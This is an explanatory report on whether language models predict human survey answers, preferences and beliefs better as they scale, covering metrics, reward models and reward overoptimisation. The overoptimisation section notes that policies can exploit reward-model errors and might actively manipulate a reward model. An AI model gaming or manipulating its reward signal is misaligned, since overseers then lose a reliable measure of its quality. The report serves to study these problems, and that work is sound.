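# How well language models predict human preferences and mental states as they scale

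## What it means to measure how well a model knows people

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text to predict how a text continues. People wrote most of that text, and much of it records what they like, choose, believe and argue about. A model that predicts text well might therefore predict people well too, and researchers have built many tests of this. They ask models how a country will split on a survey question, what a volunteer will choose in a laboratory game, which of two answers a reader will prefer, or where a character in a story will look for a lost object. Part of the interest is practical, because surveys and experiments are slow and expensive, and a model that forecast their results could replace some of them.

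The tests can also be used to check part of an argument about AI safety. According to this argument, more capable models predict people better, so a capable enough AI system will know what its principal (the particular person or organisation it serves) wants, and the only doubt is whether it will be motivated to act accordingly. The argument has other premises, but researchers can measure its starting claim, that models predict people better as they scale.

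### Base models, post-training and loss

A language model is first trained only to predict text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). This stage produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with four more questions, because some texts, such as exam papers, list questions one after another.

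Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually includes instruction tuning, on examples of requests and suitable responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and further training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. Many recent models are also rewarded in training for working through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says, roughly, that the model gains knowledge in the prediction stage and that post-training gives access to it. If so, what a model has learned about people comes mostly from the prediction stage, and post-training can make that knowledge easier or harder to get out.

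The usual measure of the first stage is loss. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the model reads "I really like", its loss on the next word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The model's loss on a test text is the average over all the tokens, measured in nats. Lower is better, and the loss is highest when the model gives a very low probability to the token that actually comes next. AI companies' reports often call this quantity log-perplexity.

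Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a long series of models on web text, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and found that loss followed a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in computing power. For computing power the law has the form

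L = aC^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with slope −b, which is why the graphs in this literature nearly always have logarithmic axes.

The exponent b was about 0.05, provided the experimenters divided the computing power well between a larger model and more data. With that exponent, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11%. The loss falls predictably, but halving it takes 2^20 times the computing power, or about a million times as much.

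The formula cannot hold forever, because it would take the loss towards zero, and no reader can predict every next word of a text. Later researchers therefore add a constant to the right-hand side, which *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes as the irreducible loss, or the entropy of natural text. An exponent fitted on web text also may not apply to forecasts of people. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate line for each social task, then a second curve from loss to accuracy, because the same fall in loss may add many right answers on one task and hardly any on another.

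### Four things to predict

"Predicting people" covers at least four different tasks, and a model can be good at one and poor at the next.

The broadest thing a model can be asked to predict is how a population's answers are distributed. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) pooled 20 datasets of surveys, games and moral dilemmas and asked models what share of people chose each option. In one question, a train is about to kill five people, and flipping a switch would divert it to a track where it would kill two. The model has to predict what fraction of participants chose to flip the switch. The population is whoever took part, which for some datasets is a representative national sample and for others is a pool of paid online workers in the United States.

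A narrower target is the distribution of answers within a subgroup, such as people aged 30 to 49 or people who attend religious services. Hu and colleagues define each subgroup by a single attribute, because combining attributes leaves too few respondents for a reliable figure. Ziems and colleagues use the World Values Survey, a questionnaire given in many countries, and define groups by seven attributes at once, including country, age, education and religiosity. They keep only questions that at least 30 members of the group answered.

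Another target is one person's answer. Knowing that 70% of a group would agree gives only the odds for any one member. Ziems and colleagues also use a study that has followed the same Americans since 1986. The model receives a respondent's answers from earlier rounds and has to predict that person's answer to a question in the 2019 round. This target is the closest to the argument about principals, but researchers have studied it less than the others because rich records of individuals are harder to get than survey tables. The same person might also have answered differently on another day, so *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) defines the target as the whole distribution of plausible actions, even for one persona in one situation.

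The last target is what a character in a story believes. In the classic false-belief task, which psychologists devised in 1983 to study young children, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, and the object is moved while they are away. The correct prediction is that the person will look in the old place. This answer comes from the story alone rather than from a survey, so knowledge of public opinion doesn't help. The task tests whether a model can work out what someone thinks from what that person has and has not seen.

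### Prediction and agreement

Predicting a person's choice is different from agreeing with it. A doctor may expect a patient to refuse an operation and still think the patient is wrong to refuse. Studies of language models measure both prediction and agreement, sometimes under the same name.

A researcher can ask a model for its own judgment, as in "Should the driver flip the switch?", and compare the reply with what most people say. This measures agreement. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) measures it by comparing a model's distribution of opinions with that of a human population and scoring the match from 0 to 1. To measure prediction, the researcher would instead ask, "What percentage of participants flip the switch?" An assistant whose post-training has given it firm moral views may score badly on the first question and well on the second. The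 reverse can happen when a model gives the majority's answer but can't estimate how large the minority is.

An AI system that serves a principal needs to be able to predict that principal's preferences. It can book the right concert, for example, without sharing the principal's taste in music. High agreement with people in general is weak evidence that a system could predict the preferences of someone with unusual tastes.

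The distinction is less clear for base models. A base model has no settled point of view, and the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" after a survey question reflect how its training texts tend to continue. Hu and colleagues take the base model's forecast directly from those probabilities. They ask assistants to write out the percentages instead, because that method gave clearly better results for instruction-tuned models. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore get different scores if a study elicited answers in a way that suited only one of them.

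### The metrics, on one example

Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, 70 say yes and 30 say no, and a model's forecast is 60% yes and 40% no.

Accuracy is the share of individual answers that the model gets right. If the model has no information about individuals, it does best by answering yes for everyone, which is right 70 times in 100. It would give those same answers whether it forecast a 60/40 split or a 99/1 split, so both forecasts get the same accuracy. Accuracy can even be lower for a model that represents the group better. One that drew its answers at random in the true proportions would match the group's overall split but be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Some studies therefore report a second score. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025), for instance, has an accuracy score for single responses and a distribution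 score for the aggregate.

Correlation measures how closely a model's forecasts rise and fall with people's actual answers across several questions. If people split 50/50 on one question and 30/70 on another, and the model forecasts 50/50 and 40/60, the correlation is a perfect 1.0, even though the model predicts only half the real difference between the questions. A high correlation means that a model has ranked questions, or experimental results, in the right order, but the sizes it predicts may still be wrong.

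Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' shares for each option. Here that is (0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.10. The result is the fraction of people who would have to change their answer for the distributions to match. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures the extra loss that a forecaster suffers from using the wrong distribution. Multiply each true share by the logarithm of the true share over the forecast share, and add:

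0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.02 nats

The KL divergence is exactly the difference between the average loss of the 60/40 forecast and that of the true 70/30 split. The 60/40 forecast has an average loss of 0.632 nats on these people's answers. The true split would still have a loss of 0.611 nats, because people disagree with one another and the forecaster cannot know which person gave which answer.

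| Forecast (truth is 70/30) | Accuracy when the model picks its likelier answer | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 70% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60/40 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 50/50 | 50% (coin flip) | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 99/1 | 70% | 0.29 | 0.78 |

The bottom row describes an overconfident model. It correctly picks the most common human answer, so it scores full marks for accuracy, but its total variation distance is worse than that of a forecaster who knows nothing, and its KL divergence is far worse. KL divergence heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to an answer that many people choose. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) points out another property of KL divergence as a drawback, which is that it is asymmetric. Swapping the human and model distributions in the bottom row changes it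 from 0.78 to 0.31, so two studies that report "the KL divergence" may have computed different things.

Both distances also ignore the order of the options. On a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", a forecast that is off by one step counts the same as one that is off by four. Some researchers therefore add Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far along the scale the answers would have to move for the two distributions to match. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) uses it on five-point ratings, alongside KL divergence and a rank correlation.

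### Floors and ceilings

These scores mean little without a baseline, which is the score a predictor would get with no relevant knowledge. Depending on the task, the baseline may come from guessing at random, predicting an equal share for every option, or always giving the majority answer. In a false-belief story with two hiding places, a coin flip gets half the items right. If a model predicts individual answers with 70% accuracy, it has learned something when people split evenly. When 70% of people say yes, the same accuracy shows no knowledge of individuals, because always answering yes would score just as well.

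Hu and colleagues score models by how much they improve on an equal split. They divide the model's total variation distance by that of an equal split, subtract the result from 1 and multiply by 100, so an equal split scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. In the running example the distances are 0.10 and 0.20, so the 60/40 forecast scores 50. In practice they divide by the equal split's average distance over a whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero on a question where people split evenly. The best of the 45 models they tested scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero, which means they were less accurate, on average, than a forecast that every answer is equally popular.

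The same forecast can score quite differently depending on the metric. The 60/40 forecast closes half the gap between an equal split and the truth when the gap is measured by total variation. It closes about three quarters of the gap when measured by KL divergence, because its divergence from the truth is 0.02, roughly a quarter of the equal split's 0.08.

Scores also have a ceiling, because people disagree with each other when they judge the same thing and do not always repeat their own earlier answers. A perfect score is therefore often impossible. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports both a baseline and a human ceiling for labelling political speech. It measures agreement rather than prediction, but the same logic applies. The total variation distance between the combined labels of several models and those of human annotators was 0.49,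 compared with 0.75 for a randomised baseline and 0.45 between one set of human annotators and another. The combined models thus closed 0.26 of the 0.30 gap between the baseline and the human ceiling. Four single models, at 0.57 to 0.59, closed more than half of it.

Small samples further lower the best score a model can get. If 30 people in a subgroup answer a question and the true share of yes answers is 70%, the observed share will typically be off by about 8 percentage points by chance. A model that knew the true share exactly would still show an average total variation distance of about 0.07. Part of the error that studies report for narrow subgroups therefore comes from the survey's small samples.

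### Old models and lasting trends

Most studies in this field tested models that were older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has the top score in SimBench. The controlled experiments of Ziems and colleagues used between 10^18 and 10^20 operations per model, and the larger open models they added had at most 70 billion parameters. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used up to 10^26 operations, according to a company statement reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong. That is up to a million times as many as the largest controlled run used. A millionfold increase halves the loss when the exponent is 0.05.

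Computing power explains only part of the change. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. That later stage has mattered a great deal. OpenAI's published losses for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, are nearly the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, attributes the company's progress over that period almost entirely to post-training and the move to reasoning models. A scaling law fitted to base models would have missed most of that progress.

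Absolute scores therefore go out of date quickly. A score of 40.8 out of 100 describes one model from early 2025 and should not be taken as the limit of what language models can do. Comparisons stay accurate for longer, such as whether larger models in a family beat smaller ones, how steeply scores rise with size, and which groups or tasks remain hard as the rest improve, but these can change too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI measured that loss on text from its own codebase, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the same models predict people.

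## Reward models: predicting which of two answers people prefer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs more ratings than people can supply, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. It scores an answer to a prompt, and should give the higher score to whichever of two answers people prefer. Researchers have trained reward models of many sizes, often on the same labels, so comparing them is a good first check on whether larger models predict people's preferences better.

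### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. For each pair, a person reads two answers to the same prompt, such as two summaries of one Reddit post, and picks the better one. To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with a layer that outputs a single number, r.

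A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a probability:

P(first answer preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r1 − r2)))

As with text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, here the person's choice.

| r1 − r2 | Predicted chance that the person prefers the first answer | Loss if so | Loss if not |
|---|---|---|---|
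| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen answers up and those of rejected answers down. Each prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

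The formula also forces the predictions to be consistent with one another. If the model predicts that people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it has to predict that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It cannot represent a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If half the public strongly prefers A and the other half strongly prefers B, the best it can do is give the two answers equal scores.

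In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked the predicted probabilities by grouping pairs of answers by score difference and counting how often people had preferred the higher-scoring one. The predictions of a model trained only on judgments of helpfulness matched these rates very closely, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. Models were less accurate at picking the preferred answer when both answers had high scores, partly because two good answers are harder to tell apart.

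### Early results, 2020 to 2022

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) gave the first detailed figures on how a reward model's accuracy changes with its size. Its seven reward models had 160 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the model's size added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the data added about 1.1. At that rate, a model ten times larger would be about 6 points more accurate.

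The people whose choices the models were predicting often disagreed. Two paid annotators who judged the same pair picked the same summary 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on one subset, and about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was nearly as accurate as a single human. On news articles, which it had not trained on, it matched annotators' choices 66.5% of the time, while annotators matched each other 66.9% of the time. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When an editor had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the model preferred it only 63% of the time.

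Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared reward models with models trained to imitate good answers. Reward models improved faster with size on tasks where answers vary in quality, such as summarizing, but the two methods performed about equally on tasks where answers are either right or wrong, such as writing working code. Askell and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare chatbots of different sizes. Ratings rose steadily from about 200 million parameters to 13 billion, then hardly changed up to 52 billion. They attributed the plateau to the raters, who had brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly; a reward model trained on such ratings can't learn differences the raters missed.

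In 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues) extended the method from summaries to general instructions. Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on conversations. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size and of the amount of data. On about 320 comparisons, their largest model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labeled its training data.

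The evidence so far favours scale, but most of these tests used new labels from the same annotators on the same kind of text. Even under those conditions, more data does not always help. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) varied the amount of training data in four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and found that, for most datasets, more data brought no improvement on most tasks.

### WorldPM: 15 million votes from a forum

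*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on about 15 million preference pairs, far more than annotators could produce. The pairs came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. Two answers to the same question form a pair if their net votes differ, counting one extra vote for the answer the asker accepted. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on each pair once and measured their Bradley-Terry loss on 12 other test sets. The results differed by the kind of test.

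In three adversarial test sets, the bad answer looks good but contains a planted error, misses the question or leaves something out. Loss on these sets fell as a power law with more training data at all three model sizes.

Six were objective, meaning that a program or an answer key can check the answers. They covered code, mathematics, expert knowledge and following exact instructions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six. The 7-billion model improved weakly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion model improved on all six.

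The remaining three sets were subjective. One used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous chatbots. Another, HelpSteer2, used trained annotators with written guidelines, and the third used GPT-4 as the judge. Loss on these sets soon levelled off or began to rise. The 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models scored about the same, but the smallest model differed from both.

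The subjective tests are the ones that matter for the claim that larger models predict people better. The other nine mostly measure whether a model can pick the correct answer, and a model can learn to spot a wrong proof without learning anything about people's tastes.

Wang and colleagues suspected that style was hiding the improvement. Many voters like long, heavily formatted replies, so a model that has learned to ignore length will lose points on a test based on their votes. The models in the study relied less on length as training went on. On held-out StackExchange pairs, one model very early reached 82% accuracy where the longer answer won and stayed there, while its accuracy where the shorter answer won rose slowly from 57%.

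To check this, they gave each pair a combined score:

R = α × (difference in reward) + β × (difference in style)

Style here means length and the number of lists, headings and bold passages. α and β were fitted to the test labels separately for each model, so each model had the style adjustment that best fit the labels, and any remaining gap between models had to come from something other than style.

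With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on subjective tests, although it stayed slightly behind on GPT-4's judgments. More training data still brought no improvement. The correction also made little difference on HelpSteer2, where the loss had been just as flat. Style therefore explains part of why larger models did no better, but not why more data didn't help. Wang and colleagues call the effect of data an open question, and suspect that the preferences of forum voters and the people in the tests also differ in ways other than style.

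Their later experiments support that suspicion. They also trained the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter models on three ordinary preference datasets, without the forum votes, and measured accuracy with the style correction.

| Training data | Chatbot Arena votes, 7B → 72B | Expert-knowledge questions, 7B → 72B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 63.3% → 64.8% | 63.6% → 70.2% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 63.2% → 65.1% | 65.6% → 72.4% |
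| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 66.2% → 68.1% | 68.0% → 79.0% |

The larger model predicted votes better in all three cases, by 1.4 to 2.0 points. This is about half a point per doubling of size, much less than the 1.8 points per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues found on summaries. On knowledge questions, the gain was 7 to 11 points. Training first on the forum votes added another 0.6 to 1.9 points on Arena votes, so StackExchange does contain information that helps predict chatbot users' votes, once the model has also been trained on labels closer to the target.

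### Three other attempts to scale

A reward model can also write down its reasons before it chooses. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to sort each prompt into one of two types. For a chat question, the model writes weighted criteria and judges both answers against them. For a mathematics or coding question, it solves the problem first and then compares both answers with its solution. The models first learned from worked examples by stronger models, then from a reward of 1 for picking the answer labelled as better and −1 for picking the other.

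Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 73.9% at 7 billion parameters to 77.8% at 14 billion and 81.2% at 32 billion. Accuracy also rose when models could write up to 8,192 tokens before deciding, instead of 512. Chen and colleagues call the effect of size a scaling law, but they fitted their line to only three model sizes. None of the benchmarks consists of ordinary users' votes, and they include a good deal of mathematics and code, where a larger model scores higher just because it is better at solving the problems.

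On the same benchmarks, larger versions of some older reward models scored no better than smaller ones. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter version averaged 73.9% and its 20-billion version 73.6%. The first Skywork models averaged 77.5% at 8 billion parameters and 73.8% at 27 billion, but they were built on different companies' language models, Llama and Gemma, so the gap may not be due to size.

The cleanest power law comes from POLAR, a method that Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They trained five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted

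L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

where N is the number of parameters. The fit is very good (R² = 0.989), and each doubling of size cuts the loss by about 3%.

This loss measures how well the model can tell language models apart by their writing, and the power law shows that larger models get steadily better at this. In this stage of training, the model sees a prompt and three answers, two written by one language model and the third by another, and has to give the pair written by the same model the higher score. No person judges the answers, so the loss doesn't measure human preference.

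Training on human rankings comes afterwards, in a short second stage. Dou and colleagues then tested versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters on human preferences. The two performed about the same, although the formula predicts a 6% lower loss for the larger one. Models that skipped the first stage were also competitive on this test. The 7-billion version was better for training other models, a different measure of quality that the next section covers.

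Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, kept their models small and focused on the labels. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Human annotators first checked a small set, using search engines to verify facts and running code to test it. Language models then labelled more pairs, prompted with similar human-checked examples. In each round the team looked for new pairs that resembled those the reward model had got wrong. For most of the data, they used reward models to identify reliable labels and language models to judge the doubtful cases.

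In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting model. With checked pairs, scores rose as the data grew, and about 290,000 pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to pass the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

How people did the checking also mattered. In a smaller experiment, the starting model averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4. Giving annotators guidance on what each user wanted raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 74.2. The tools mostly help annotators find out which answer is correct, so part of the improvement comes from better knowledge of facts rather than of people.

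### User votes and RewardBench 2

The most direct way to test predictions of what ordinary users like is to compare them with users' votes. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues) uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by 6,120 people on replies from 20 language models. On the harder prompts, always picking the longer answer matched the voter's choice 59.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model. The best predictor in the comparison, a panel of 2024 language models acting as judges, matched it 68.6% of the time.

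Size had no consistent effect there. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beat the 27-billion one by almost 6 points, and InternLM2's 7-billion model beat its 20-billion one by 1 point. But Athene's score rose from 64.6% at 8 billion parameters to 66.6% at 70 billion, and Starling's rose from 58.9% at 7 billion to 62.9% at 34 billion.

RewardBench, the older standard test, uses pairs of answers about chat, safety and reasoning. Top models now score above 90% on it, and Liu and colleagues found that gains at that level often did not bring gains on other tests. Its successor, RewardBench 2, is harder because the model must pick the best of several answers. It covers factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties between equally good answers.

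The Skywork paper reports results on both RewardBench 2 and the Arena votes. Its vote scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet match those on Frick and colleagues' harder prompts, so the two rankings appear to use the same set and the 59.8% baseline applies here too.

| Predictor | RewardBench 2 | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 61.3 | 65.3 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 | 67.6 |
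| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 69.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 70.6 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 77.3 |
| Same, plus discarded pairs with labels reversed | 86.5 | 79.8 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B (older data) | 76.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 64.9 | 67.7 |

The four Qwen3 models come from one family and were trained on the same pairs, so they give the fairest comparison of sizes. Their accuracy on votes rises with each increase in size, by about 1.4 points per doubling. This gain is close to the 2020 figure for summaries, and it is evidence that WorldPM's flat curves don't hold for subjective preferences in general.

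The rest of the table shows that factors other than size also have large effects. A model with 0.6 billion parameters and the new data predicts votes better than a 70-billion model with older data. At 8 billion parameters, the model built on Llama beats the one built on Qwen3 by 6.7 points, which is more than the total gain from increasing size from 0.6 to 8 billion. Frick and colleagues point out that they can collect new votes at any time, and repeating the test on votes cast after the models were trained would show whether the lead holds.

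RewardBench 2 is a weaker guide to what people like. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, its scores rise by 17 points, while accuracy at predicting people's votes rises by 5. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used no human preferences and still raised RewardBench 2 scores by up to 7.7 points on average, by training models to match the beginnings of mathematical web documents with their continuations. If such training raises scores, much of the test must measure general competence.

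### How far disagreement limits accuracy

For preference pairs, the rate at which annotators agree gives an estimate of the ceiling. Suppose that every pair has one answer that people on the whole prefer, and that each annotator independently picks it with probability q. Two annotators agree when both pick it or both miss it:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If they agree 75% of the time, solving for q gives

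q = (1 + √(2 × 0.75 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.85

A model that always predicted the shared preference would match a given label 85% of the time, the highest accuracy possible. A second person judging the same pair would match the label only 75% of the time, because both that person and the labeler make errors. A reward model can therefore predict people's choices better than another person's choice would, and a model that is only as accurate as one human may still be able to improve by 10 percentage points.

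We can check this reasoning against the summary data. Agreement of 72% gives q = 0.83. A majority vote of three such annotators would be right 92% of the time, and it should agree 78% of the time with a researcher who errs as often as a single annotator. When Stiennon and colleagues took such a vote, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Most of the disagreement on that task therefore seems to have come from errors that averaging removes. The annotators had trained on written instructions about what makes a good summary, so this may not hold for people who are only asked which answer they prefer.

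The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows two pairs from the same collection of summaries, one on which annotators split 11 to 11 and one on which they were unanimous. If half of all pairs were unanimous and half were coin flips, two annotators would still agree 75% of the time, but the best possible model would score only 75%. When annotators agree 75% of the time, the best possible accuracy is therefore between 75% and 85%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

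The ceiling for Arena votes is unknown because each visitor judges replies to their own prompt, and no second person judges the same pair. But if 79.8% is a fair score, applying the formula in reverse implies that two voters judging the same pair would agree at least 68% of the time. The many models that scored in the sixties would then be well below the ceiling, and human inconsistency would not be what limited their scores.

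All of this treats disagreement as error. Suppose instead that 85% of people always prefer the concise answer and 15% always prefer the detailed one. Two people picked at random still agree about 75% of the time, and a model that doesn't know who is judging still cannot exceed 85% accuracy. But a model that reaches 85% is now right every time for the majority and wrong every time for the other 15%. Collecting more labels per pair and taking a majority vote makes this worse, because it removes the minority's preference from the data.

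Knowing who is judging would raise the ceiling to 100% in this example, which is why people build personalised reward models. If the disagreement were pure error, knowing the judge would not help. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by asking the same person the same question again later. Someone who errs at random will repeat their choice 75% of the time, while someone with a settled taste will repeat it every time. For an AI system with a single principal, the ceiling depends on how consistent that person is, and you cannot tell from a high score on other people's votes whether the principal belongs to the 85% or the 15%.

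## What reward-model accuracy says about results under optimisation

The accuracies in the previous section were measured on fixed pairs of answers that had already been written and labelled. In practice, developers use a reward model to improve another model, called the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce high-scoring answers. Both methods favour high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

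### Why fixed pairs can mislead

Suppose that a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and that both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Shown two random answers, this model picks the better one 75% of the time, which is a respectable accuracy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens when a system selects answers by such a score. With both averages set to zero,

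expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores two points above the mean is only one point better on average, and the other point is error. The policy still improves as selection gets stricter, but only by half as much as its score rises.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy changes. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then lengthen its answers past the point where extra length helps.

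*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reward model's accuracy depends on the source of the answers. One reward model was right on 76.2% of pairs from UltraFeedback, the public dataset it had been trained on, but on only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy it would be used to train. The policy had not yet been trained on the reward model's scores, so the drop came entirely from the change in the source of the answers.

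Razin and colleagues also showed that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy slowly. Reinforcement learning makes answers that score above the policy's average more likely, and the further above average they score, the larger the increase. If all the answers a policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, it learns very slowly. When they moved a perfectly accurate reward model's scores closer together without changing their order, the policy improved more slowly than it did with less accurate reward models. Accuracy mattered more in long training runs, where policies trained on inaccurate scores stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

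### The gold set-up

To see when a policy stops improving, researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of new answers, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on 90,000 of those pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy, and could use the gold model to score every answer during optimisation.

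As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α sets the early rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the errors catch up. The score peaks at d = α/2β. They chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with βd replaced by β ln d.

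Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so the larger models helped only by withstanding more optimisation.

This is better evidence that scale helps than accuracy on fixed pairs is, but it concerns a model's preferences rather than people's. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can differ from what people really want, and that their set-up leaves this error out. They also thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might no longer hold for policies that could.

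### Judges that reason before answering

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the gold set-up to creative writing. Its reward models read two stories and name the better one. Some answer directly, while others write out their reasons first, as the RM-R1 models do.

The researchers started with pairs of human-written Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the preferred one. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold judge. They then used its labels on further pairs to train smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each training step, a policy with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote two stories for each of many prompts, the judge picked the better one, and the policy was adjusted towards the kind of story picked.

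The reasoning judges matched the gold judge's labels more often than the direct judges did at every size, but training with the direct judges usually produced the better policy. The table compares the highest rating each policy reached with the gold judge, on the Elo scale used in chess.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of direct over reasoning judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
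| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

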